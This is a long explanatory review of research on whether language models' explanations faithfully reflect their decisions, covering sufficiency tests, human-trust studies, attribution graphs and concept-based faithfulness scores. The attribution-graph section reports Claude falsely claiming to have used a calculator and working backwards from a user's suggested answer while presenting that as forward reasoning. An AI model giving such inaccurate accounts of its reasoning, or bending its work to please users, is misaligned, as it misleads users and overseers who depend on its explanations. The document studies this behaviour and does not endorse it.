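Suppose a model rejects a nurse's loan application and writes, "The applicant started her job four months ago. Repaying a five-year loan requires a steady income." Both sentences are true, but the rejection does not follow from them, because many people who started a job four months ago have a steady income. The argument is incomplete without a premise that makes her short time in the job a reason to refuse the loan, and most readers will supply one without noticing.

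One reader might assume that a loan applicant who started a job four months ago was rejected because new employees are easy to dismiss. Another might assume it was because a lender cannot confirm someone's income from four payslips. Both would find the rejection reasonable, and neither would suspect that the other had understood it differently. But they would disagree about whether to lend to a judge who took up a post for life four months ago, or to a factory worker whose job of ten years ends next month.

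| Applicant | If the worry is dismissal | If the worry is proof of income |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, four months in an ordinary job | reject | reject |
| Judge, four months in a post for life | approve | reject |
| Factory worker, ten years in a job about to end | reject | approve |

A premise here is only a rule that fits the model's decisions, and the model may not represent it internally at all. The bank can submit the judge's application to find out which of these two rules fits. But somebody first has to notice the gap in the explanation, and a reader who has already filled it in is unlikely to notice it.

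The missing premise may also be one that no lender would defend, as in Gemma's case, where it concerned the applicant's grammar.

### Measuring what is missing

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, call an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's output. The idea comes from methods that explain a decision by selecting parts of the input. To test such a selection, researchers keep the selected parts, vary the rest and see whether the output stays the same. An explanation in ordinary prose does not select parts of the input in this way, so Nguyen and colleagues consider other inputs that could have the same explanation. The condition for sufficiency is then:

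p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x′) q(x′ | e)

Here x is the original input, e the explanation and y a possible answer. The left side is the probability that the model answers y when given x. The right side is the average probability of y over the alternative inputs x′, weighted by how likely each x′ is given e.

Suppose the model rejects the nurse with a probability of 95 per cent, and ten other applications fit its explanation. Six come from ordinary employees, whom it also rejects with a probability of 95 per cent, and four from people in posts for life, whom it rejects with a probability of 5 per cent. The average is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 5 = 59 per cent, so the explanation is insufficient. If all ten came from ordinary employees, the average would be 95 per cent and the explanation would be sufficient. Nguyen and colleagues prove that whenever inputs that share an explanation lead to different outputs,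 the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another.

Someone therefore has to choose the distribution, and Nguyen and colleagues leave the choice to the model. The model answers the original question and writes an explanation. It then writes alternative inputs based on that explanation and answers each one under the original instructions. The researchers score how well these answers match the original one, and they call the score self-consistent sufficiency (SCSuff).

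This arrangement favours the model. If the model rejects new employees only when they are easy to dismiss, it may also invent only employees who are easy to dismiss, and its explanation will pass the test without mentioning dismissal. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues found that models' explanations were generally insufficient. SCSuff scores agreed with tests that alter a single feature, wherever such tests were possible. Unlike those tests, SCSuff does not require researchers to guess in advance what an explanation might omit.

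A low score does not always mean that the explanation omitted something important. The model has to invent whole inputs from a few sentences, and if it does so carelessly, its answers may vary for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. A high score can also mislead, because an explanation can score well without giving any reason. For example, an explanation that calls the nurse's application "a clear case for refusal" could lead the model to invent other clear cases for refusal.

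The scores correlated only weakly with a model's size, its accuracy or how evenly it spread its answers over the options. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models are much better at editing a text to reverse their own predictions, but that skill apparently does not come with more sufficient explanations. This result is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' finding that explanations help predict a model's answers, since an explanation can remove a third of a predictor's errors and still omit much of what the answer depends on.

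Nguyen and colleagues could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's activations at the final token, and they suggest using these predictions to detect and improve insufficient explanations. That could be useful, but it doesn't mean that the model has a record of what it omitted. Activations also reflect the kind of question the model is answering, and some kinds may be harder to explain in full.

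*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests individual factors instead of whole explanations. Models chose from a fixed list the three factors they said mattered most to a decision. To measure whether a factor was sufficient, the researchers kept it, removed the other information they could change, and counted how often the output stayed the same. The models' rankings partly agreed with these measurements, but the three factors they named were not reliably the three strongest. The method tests each factor separately, so it could give a low score to a factor that matters only in combination with another.

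### Insufficient explanations can be true

Striking a match explains why it lit, although it also needed oxygen. People leave out the oxygen because everyone takes it for granted. Similarly, the nurse's four months in her job are a true reason for the rejection if a longer time would have led to approval. The explanation gives a correct reason, even though it doesn't meet the requirement to disclose every critical cause.

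As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, explanations have to leave something out. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves the stronger claim that no single simplified explanation can remain faithful under every distribution of inputs. An error about a rare type of case may go unnoticed until such cases become common. A bank could describe its model for years as one that "rejects people who are new in their jobs", then begin lending to judges and find that the description does not hold for them, although the model has not changed.

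An explanation can also be sufficient but false. In the two-postcode example, "income too low" would account for all five rejections even if the model had used only the postcode, so a high sufficiency score does not show which factor the model used.

### How readers fill the gap

Whether an omission does harm depends on what readers assume in its place, and a model can influence those assumptions. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to everyday questions, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o had written an argument for and an argument against each answer. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The intended answer is a bedroom, and the argument against it is that people in many households share bedrooms. The question does not mention a shared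 household, but a reader who imagines one will find the answer less plausible.

Arguments against correct answers lowered their average rating by 1.39 points on questions about social situations and by 1.08 on general common-sense questions. Arguments for wrong answers raised their average rating by 0.47 and 0.45 points respectively. Arguments for correct answers slightly lowered their ratings, perhaps because defending something obvious made readers doubt it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so part of each change could be due to different raters. But different raters cannot explain why arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings about as much as arguments against them lowered them.

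Palta and colleagues told GPT-4o which side to take, so it was not explaining its own decisions. But they show that a text can change people's judgement without adding evidence, just by drawing attention to circumstances that might apply.

A more orderly explanation might help readers see what it assumes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting reasoning. They used 27 problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats, and inserted one error into each of 42 of the resulting texts. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for errors, rated how much they would rely on the reasoning and chose the format they preferred.

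| Format | Preferred it (per cent) | Saw an error in correct reasoning (per cent) | Located a real error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.0 | 12.5 | 60.0 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22.0 | 7.7 | 95.5 |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0.0 | 12.5 | 73.2 |
| Plan, then solution | 26.0 | 19.2 | 57.1 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22.0 | 20.8 | 90.5 |
| Reusable template | 14.0 | 17.4 | 52.2 |

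In a study by Lim and colleagues, the most popular format, a plan followed by its solution, was among the worst for finding errors. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, participants most often chose the series of smaller questions, which had the highest rate of false alarms. Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both performance measures and received the highest ratings for reliance and ease of understanding.

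The false-alarm rates are weak evidence because each comes from a small number of judgements. In this part of the study, each participant judged one text per format, and many of those texts contained errors, which left few judgements of correct reasoning. Rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent would fit 2 mistakes in 26 judgements and 5 in 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The formats differed more in how often participants located real errors, but some of the inserted errors may have been easier to spot than others. In the factual problems, the researchers inserted errors into only two of the formats.

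Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step introduced an important supporting fact or rule. On three of the six formats, participants agreed little more than chance (scores of 0.05 to 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If readers cannot agree on which premises a text contains, they will probably struggle to spot one that is missing. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who inspected long chains of thought had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when a model corrected itself or changed direction. They asked for shorter texts that highlighted the assumptions.

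### Does an explanation help people reject wrong answers?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who could follow an argument but usually could not check it. The participants were 125 high-school graduates, split into five groups of 25. Each participant judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight difficult science and maths problems were right, earning 25 cents per correct judgment. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments both for and against it.

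Without an explanation, people accepted 60.4 per cent of the right answers and 54.2 per cent of the wrong ones. With an argument for the answer, they accepted more of both, 74.0 and 58.0 per cent. With the full reasoning, they accepted 75.0 per cent of the right answers but about as many wrong ones as without an explanation, 54.0 per cent. People shown arguments on both sides accepted 67.7 per cent of the right answers and 46.9 per cent of the wrong ones, the lowest share of wrong answers in any group.

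Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their own figures contradict this for reasoning traces and support it only weakly for one-sided arguments, where each rate comes from about 100 judgements and a rise from 54.2 to 58.0 per cent could be chance. They also write that both kinds of text increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But false trust was highest, at 47.3 per cent, in the group that saw no explanation, and between 40.9 and 43.9 per cent in the others.

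Participants' ratings are better evidence that people mistake plausible text for an account of how a model works. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided arguments after a different model, DeepSeek-R1, had already answered. Yet participants found these arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the full reasoning.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) finds that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanation or were given links to sources. A missing premise is harder to notice than an inconsistency because no sentences on the page conflict.

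Explanations can also teach readers something. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 28.97 per cent and their confidence by 24.73 per cent. Hong and Roth's volunteers hardly improved, but their task was to predict a model's answers. An explanation with good information about a subject can help people judge that subject even if the model did not use the information.

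### Researchers as readers

Researchers also read explanations, and some of them build systems that work only if a chain of thought describes the model's computation. To estimate how many do so, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv, up to June 2025, that mentioned chains of thought in their abstracts and had at least eight pages. GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper and assigned it to one of five levels:

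- no claim that the chain of thought makes the model interpretable
- a passing claim, which the authors could delete without changing any result
- a chain of thought shown to people as an explanation, with nothing else resting on it
- a method that treats the chain as an account of the model's process, for example to diagnose its errors
- an argument about safety or deployment that relies on the chain

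To separate the last two levels from the rest, GPT-4o had to identify which of a paper's claims would be false if chains of thought did not reflect the model's computation. It placed 18.6 per cent of the papers at the fourth level and 3.1 per cent at the fifth, for the total of 21.7 per cent that Barez and colleagues report. Another 15.2 per cent only showed chains of thought to people as explanations.

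The true share may be lower. When the researchers classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's for 80 per cent of them. But they disagreed with GPT-4o about ten of the papers it had put in the top two levels, and put nine of these in the lowest. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 in the top two levels, as its overall rate suggests, the researchers rejected nearly half of those labels. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought inside a method, for instance as a training signal, but did not claim that this made the model interpretable.

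The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers, or 40 per cent) and autonomous systems (14 of 37, or 38 per cent). In law and finance it was 3 of 13 (23 per cent). The samples are small, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 26 to 56 per cent for medicine, 24 to 54 for autonomous systems and 8 to 50 for law and finance. Medicine and autonomous systems probably rely on chains of thought more than average, but the law and finance sample is too small to support any comparison.

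Barez and colleagues describe a system that estimates the likelihood of lung cancer from a chest scan and writes out its reasons step by step. A doctor could check those reasons against the scan and medical knowledge. But if the reasons leave out a premise, the doctor may supply one from medical training and conclude that the system reasons as doctors do.

### Judging an explanation by what people can do with it

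In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should also evaluate explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They would keep faithfulness as a criterion because, in their view, "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

The explanation given to the nurse does badly by this standard, although both of its sentences are true. If the model's decisions depend on the risk of dismissal, she should send a letter from her hospital confirming that her post is permanent. If they depend on proof of income, she should send payslips from her previous job. She can't tell from the explanation which to send, and checking its sentences one by one would not reveal that problem.

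Successful action is weaker evidence of why the model made its decision. The nurse could wait a year and reapply with more security and more payslips. If the model then approved her, she would know that the delay had helped but not which premise had been missing, and she might have waited unnecessarily. To act well, she needs a correct account of how the decision depends on facts about her, but she does not need to know the mechanism behind it.

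Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend a use in which faithfulness matters less. A model could present arguments for a person to evaluate and leave the decision to them. For example, it could give a doctor the evidence for and against a diagnosis. They value such arguments for revealing assumptions and uncertainties. This recommendation is in tension with their claim that the benefits of explanations depend on faithfulness, because a doctor can check an argument against the patient's test results whether or not it describes the model's computation.

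They propose experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations but have not run any. Palod and colleagues' study is close to such an experiment. Arguments on both sides raised the share of correct judgements from 53.8 to 60.4 per cent. The model's full reasoning raised it by the same amount, but people accepted more wrong answers. In the nurse's case, an argument against rejection might be that hospitals rarely dismiss nurses, or that her previous employer can confirm six years of earnings. Either would reveal one of the missing premises, which the bank could then test using the judge's application.

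## Single cases traced inside a model

Submitting the judge's application would show which rule fits a model's decisions, but not the steps that led to them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. For a few short calculations, they could compare the steps they found with those the model had described.

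### Attribution graphs

Activations are hard to read because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of each layer with artificial units called features. The transcoder for Claude has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. People choose the names by looking at texts in which the feature is active.

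*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, reports that for a smaller test model, the version built from features produced the same next token as the original only about half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, that make up the difference exactly. They also fix the model's attention, which determines which earlier tokens it draws information from. The resulting substitute gives the same output as the original on that one prompt.

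An attribution graph is a diagram of this substitute's computation. It links the tokens of the prompt to the active features, and the features to each other and to the possible next tokens. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is

A = a × w

where a is the activity of s and w is the weight of the connection between them. Suppose a feature for "ends in 6" has an activity of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5. It then contributes 2 to the input of the next feature, which becomes active if its contributions add up to more than its threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers delete the least influential nodes and group similar features by hand. Deleting nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour it explains.

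Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test a link by suppressing a group of features in the original model, often by setting them to the negative of their normal value. If the graph is right, the features that depend on that group should weaken, and the answer should change as the graph predicts. Unlike activation patching, this does not require a second prompt to copy activations from.

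### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When the prompt is "calc: 36+59=", Claude answers 95. In the graph, one path uses the approximate size of the numbers. It combines something near 36 with something near 60 and activates a feature for a sum near 92. Another path uses only the last digits. A feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Among numbers ending in 5, 95 is closest to 92, and the two paths together produce that answer.

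Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs a feature for the particular pair 6 and 9 because each digit contributes separately to a feature's input, and the feature responds to the total. If a single feature responded to both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, whose sums both end in 5, it would also have to respond to at least one of 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, which use the same four digits but have sums ending in 4 and 6. The model avoids this by first recognizing particular pairs, much like looking them up in a table of one-digit sums. Its method therefore differs from both the program that stored all 10,000 sums and the one that added column by column.

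Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing parts of it. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact, and Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Claude answered 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate size weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

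The answer 98 does not rule out column addition, which gives the same answer for 39 + 59 because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The estimate is better evidence against column addition, which never uses the approximate size of the numbers. Suppressing the features for approximate size also weakened features for the final sum.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the sum in a conversation, told it to answer in one word, and then asked how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, so the new wording had not made Claude switch to column addition.

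The explanation is accurate about which parts of the input the answer depends on, since both numbers affect it and the 6 and the 9 determine its last digit. But it is wrong about the steps that produce the tens digit. The graph contains no carried 1, and the explanation leaves out the estimate near 92.

The researchers traced how the model produced its answer but not how it produced its explanation, so they did not directly test whether the steps of the addition influenced the explanation. They suggest that the model was imitating people's explanations, which it learns to do separately from learning to add. The mismatch between the explanation and the graph supports this, since an explanation that drew on the steps in the graph would probably have mentioned an estimate.

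### Three written calculations

Claude explained the sum only after answering. Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought, in which Claude wrote down an intermediate value before answering.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that Claude computed the square root of 64, which is 8, and used it to reach its answer. Claude's written reasoning implied the same steps, so it was faithful in this respect.

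Another problem required cos(23423), which Claude cannot work out directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator. We can tell this is false without the graph, because Claude had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph and think that Claude was guessing. They add that it may have done something the graph did not capture, such as favouring certain digits because the cosine of a random number is often close to 1 or −1.

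In the last case, the problem also involved multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it got this value by working backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5, although its text presented the cosine as a step towards the answer. Checking the value would not have exposed this, because the true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

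Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Claude's response away from 0.8. Suppressing the features that turn 4 and 5 into 0.8, or those that promote writing an 8, made a response beginning with 8 less likely. Suppressing any group in the circuit also weakened the features that depended on it, as expected from the graph.

The researchers then varied the user's suggested answer in both problems. In the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, Claude always gave 8 as the square root of 64 and reached the correct answer, though its reasoning sometimes wavered.

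Varying the suggestion, like varying the professor's opinion in Chua and Evans's experiment, shows only that the output depends on the input. Tracing adds an account of how the suggestion had its effect. The suggestion influenced the cosine value that Claude wrote before stating a final answer. The arithmetic 5 × 0.8 = 4 is correct, but the 0.8 came from the answer, 4, that it was supposed to support.

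### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples, which they call "a biased sample", from these successes. The cases show that a model can describe its steps wrongly, but not how often it does. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they might find in the cosine problems, and an auditor without one could easily overlook a similar case.

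Successful graphs are also incomplete. Error nodes have no visible causes, so any step inside them is hidden. This makes the graphs better evidence that a step occurred than that it did not. Suppression tests support the estimate near 92 and the backwards division, but the claims that the model did not carry or calculate the cosine rest partly on the researchers' failure to find those steps.

The method also holds the model's attention fixed, so a graph can show that information about the user's 4 reached the calculation but not why the model used it. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features for flattering users or for using hints played a part, but their graphs cannot confirm this.

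The substitute may also compute the right output by different steps from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a correlation of 0.72. When they changed features in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more and more over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this problem in a toy model whose mechanism the researchers already knew. The transcoder replaced several successive steps with a sum of single-step computations, and still matched the toy model's behaviour.

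The method may have influenced what the researchers found about addition. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from several laboratories noted other evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task show table-like features instead, perhaps because transcoders break up such geometric patterns. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts are largely compatible, since both involve separate calculations that converge on a single answer. Claude described carrying the 1, but neither account includes that step.

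### Other models

Several groups have since rebuilt the method for models that anyone can download. According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's report, these versions reproduced many of the original findings, although the mechanisms were often less striking in small models. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested the method on GPT-2, an older model. Earlier research had established how GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another. The results broadly agreed with that mechanism but hinted at differences in how the transcoder divides up the computation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma 3 4B, which processes images as well as text.

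Producing a graph is now quick. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), producing one took between a few seconds and two minutes for Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Interpreting a graph takes a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work by having language models describe groups of neurons. They scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict what the group responded to and which words it promoted. On a task that people had already analysed by hand, the automatic descriptions did about as well as human ones on what the groups responded to (an average correlation of 0.77 versus 0.78) and better on the words they promoted (0.81 versus 0.65). This could help researchers examine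 more than a few chosen cases, but it does not recover steps that the graph missed.

The addition result has held up fairly well in another model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in Llama 3.1 8B. They used the model's own neurons, so their results do not depend on a transcoder. For each last digit, they looked for neurons whose influence on the answer separated sums ending in that digit from all others. They scored this separation on a scale where 0.5 is chance and both 0 and 1 are perfect. For each digit, they found at least one neuron that scored 0.9 or above, or 0.1 or below.

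Neurons that tracked the tens digit were noisier, and the researchers suggest that they may estimate the size of the whole sum, which would match the approximate path in Claude. The study also covers a whole class of sums rather than the single sum in an attribution graph. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes related work in which the same Llama model reuses one addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. That mechanism also combines parallel computations, each ambiguous on its own, to indicate a single answer.

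Studies of other models give different accounts of addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds largely separate groups of neurons for different digit positions in Llama 3 8B, which is closer to working column by column. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites research that found components for passing on carries in other models with about 7 billion parameters. So an explanation that is false for Claude 3.5 Haiku could be closer to the truth for another model.

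In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for carries inside Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers also released earlier versions from its training. Simple classifiers could read the carries from the model's activations. To test whether the model used this information, Dalton took pairs of sums that differed in whether a 1 was carried into a particular column, and swapped part of the activations between them. The swap should have changed only that column's digit. This happened in 1 of 64 pairs for an early version of the model and 8 of 64 for the final one. Dalton also tried activation patching on another 64 pairs, but it never produced the expected answer.

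These failures show that being able to read a carry inside a model is not enough to confirm an explanation that mentions one. They don't prove that Olmo doesn't use carries, because the interventions may have missed the right place or assumed the wrong form. Dalton also calls the evidence from the work on Claude about whether large models use standard algorithms suggestive but not definitive.

Dalton also examined sums that Olmo worked out in writing. In the final version, blocking the model's attention to a written statement about a carry changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to a random statement. A model that writes "carry the 1" before it answers may therefore use that 1. By contrast, when Claude made the same claim after giving a one-word answer, the claim did not match the steps that researchers traced.

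## Scoring many explanations against internal representations

Interpreting an attribution graph takes a person hours, so nobody can check thousands of explanations that way. To score a whole dataset, researchers need comparisons that a computer can make. Some researchers compare the parts of the prompt that mattered to the answer with those that mattered to the explanation. Others look in the model's activations for the concepts that an explanation cites.

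### Attribution agreement

Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of misspelled words but cites the credit score in its explanation. The misspelled words should matter a lot to the decision and little to the explanation. Attribution agreement is a way to detect this mismatch. Researchers estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then correlate the two sets of numbers.

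Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) use SHAP for this in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. SHAP hides various combinations of the prompt's tokens and estimates from the results how much each token raises or lowers the probability of the model's answer. An explanation has many tokens, so they calculate the prompt tokens' contributions to each one, scale those contributions so that their absolute values add up to 1, and average them across the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between the contributions to the answer and the contributions to the explanation. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is 1 if every prompt token contributes in the same proportion to both.

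In the loan example, the contributions to the rejection might be 0.6 from the misspelled words, 0.3 from the credit score and 0.1 from the income. If the contributions to the explanation are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the cosine similarity is

(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3) / (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.27 / 0.46 ≈ 0.59

That seems high for an explanation that gives almost no weight to the main cause. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the contributions, is −0.5 for the same numbers, because the explanation ranks the words that most affected the decision lowest.

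Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models on five tasks. The average scores for post hoc explanations ranged from −0.27 to 0.26. On every task, the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the versions without chat training.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) scored about 428,000 explanations of 85,000 answers from two Llama models. The scores depended heavily on the method used. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of common-sense questions, LIME gave an average cosine similarity of 0.08 and an average rank correlation of 0.18. Layer integrated gradients, which estimates contributions from how steeply the output changes with the input's internal representation, gave 0.02 and 0.42. Explanations of right and wrong answers scored almost the same.

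They also trained the models to prefer whichever of five explanations for an answer agreed with it best. Agreement rose, even on question sets not used in training, but the gains did not carry over from one attribution method to the other. If the training had made the explanations more faithful in general, agreement would probably have risen under both methods.

Another problem is that SHAP hides words, which produces garbled prompts unlike anything in a model's training. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria avoid this with activation patching in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025). They run the model on an altered prompt and restore one original activation at a time, which produces a grid of effects on the answer, with one entry for each token and layer. They make a second grid for the explanation and calculate the cosine similarity of the two. The score therefore reflects where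 in the network the answer and the explanation depend on the prompt, as well as which words they depend on.

### Why agreement is not faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such scores, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model could rely on the same input words for its answer and its explanation but process them in unrelated ways. In their view, a faithful explanation must draw on the same parts of the input as the answer, but an explanation that does so may still be unfaithful.

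Attribution also doesn't capture what an explanation says about the words it depends on. The explanation "The credit score played no part" depends heavily on the credit score, so it would agree well with a decision based on that score.

A low score is not conclusive either. A model might truthfully explain that a good income could not make up for the spelling mistakes. Income would then matter more to the explanation than to the decision.

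Without a known correct answer, researchers can only compare one test with another, and their results differ widely. Parcalabescu and Frank found that when Llama 2 7B judged whether one sentence follows from another, between 1 and 65 per cent of its explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2 passed some tests every time and failed others every time because it hardly reacted to edits.

### Who directed *Persona*?

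Bhan and colleagues object that attribution agreement can show whether an answer and an explanation used the same parts of a network, but not what those parts represented. They presented their method, NeuroFaith, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It extracts the concepts an explanation cites, tests each one inside the model, and reports the share that pass.

In one of their examples, a model has to complete "The country of origin of the movie maker that directed the movie Persona is". The answer is Sweden, the home country of its director, Ingmar Bergman. After the model answers and explains itself, a second model, Qwen3-32B, reads the explanation and extracts the director's name. If the explanation names Bergman, the researchers look for a representation of him in the activations that the first model computed at the film's title, before it answered.

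The test uses a technique called Patchscopes to put an activation into words. The activation replaces a placeholder in a new prompt, "What is the following? Answer briefly", and the model replies. For Gemma 2 27B, the test takes activations from seven layers and inserts each one at two depths, which gives 14 replies. The explanation counts as faithful if at least one reply contains the name given in the explanation.

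An explanation that names the wrong director can still pass as an account of the model if the activations point to the same wrong director. In another example, Gemma correctly answered that the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse was William Chomsky, but its explanation named Morris Halle as her husband. The replies from Patchscopes described Noam Chomsky, so the explanation failed. Bhan and colleagues point out that it would have passed a test that only checked for the word "spouse", which they had added to the question.

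The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed for the two-step questions, and the average percentage of cited concepts that passed for two classification tasks.

| Model | Two-step questions: right / wrong answers | News articles: right / wrong | Contract clauses: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4 / 57.6 | 54.6 / 65.1 | 58.9 / 40.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8 / 55.0 | 96.0 / 92.3 | 56.0 / 58.3 |
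| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8 / 60.2 | 74.0 / 72.4 | 53.0 / 31.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1 / 32.6 | 86.6 / 84.1 | 94.8 / 84.4 |

Bhan and colleagues conclude that right answers tend to come with more faithful explanations. That holds for most of their table, but the smallest Gemma model explained its wrong answers more faithfully than its right ones on two of the three tasks. On the two-step questions, larger Gemma models gave more faithful explanations of their right answers, but size made little difference for wrong ones.

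The 60.2 per cent for Gemma 2 27B's wrong answers is less surprising than it looks because the test checks only the first step. In 43.1 per cent of all its wrong answers, the explanation named the correct intermediate person or thing and the activations contained it, but the final answer was still wrong. For example, the model might identify Bergman and then answer "Denmark". An explanation can therefore pass even if it contains nothing true about where the error arose.

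When Gemma 2 27B answered correctly, 15.3 per cent of its explanations named the correct intermediate but Patchscopes did not find it. Bhan and colleagues call this the "explainer parrot" case. The model may have associated *Persona* directly with Sweden and worked out the director only when asked for an explanation. Or Patchscopes may have missed the director, since it examined a single token in a limited range of layers.

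On a harder set of two-step questions, the same model answered 3.4 per cent correctly. Its explanations of those answers named the correct intermediate 72.8 per cent of the time, nearly as often as on the easier set, but only 27.3 per cent passed the test. A knowledgeable reader would find most of these explanations convincing and could not tell which had passed.

Bhan and colleagues also checked whether their verdicts help locate mistakes. If a model gives the wrong country and its explanation names the wrong director, the first step probably failed. Telling the model that Bergman directed *Persona* should then help more than it would if the explanation had already named him. This difference should be larger among explanations that pass the test, because they are supposed to reflect what went wrong. The researchers used this check and two similar ones to compare NeuroFaith with attribution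 agreement and a test based on edited inputs, on three Gemma models. NeuroFaith did best in six of the nine comparisons, which is encouraging but far from decisive, and the sample had only 352 questions.

### Finding a concept and changing it

NeuroFaith's score for *Persona* depends on whether the activations contain a concept, while its score for classification depends on whether manipulating the concept changes the model's confidence in its answer.

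For example, a model might classify an article as sport and cite "athletic competitions" in its explanation. To find a direction that represents this concept, the researchers average the model's activations for texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that don't. They then run the model on the article again, subtracting more and more of this direction from the activations. If the probability of "sport" falls, the concept mattered. For one contract clause, two of the three concepts cited in the explanation passed this test, so the explanation scored 0.67.

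The second kind of score is better evidence that the model used a concept, because activations can contain information that does not influence the answer. Finding Bergman in the activations does not show that the model used him to arrive at Sweden. A stronger test would replace his representation with a Japanese director's and check whether the answer changed to Japan. Bhan and colleagues did not use their second kind of score for the two-step questions, so Gemma 2 27B's 68.8 per cent on those questions and its 74.0 per cent on news articles measure different things.

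The second score can also count a concept as important when it had little influence. For each concept, the researchers fit a straight line to the answer's probability at 11 strengths of the manipulation and test whether the slope is statistically significant. A tiny but steady fall in probability can pass this test. The preprint's formula also counts a concept as important if removing it makes the answer *more* probable, presumably because of a sign error.

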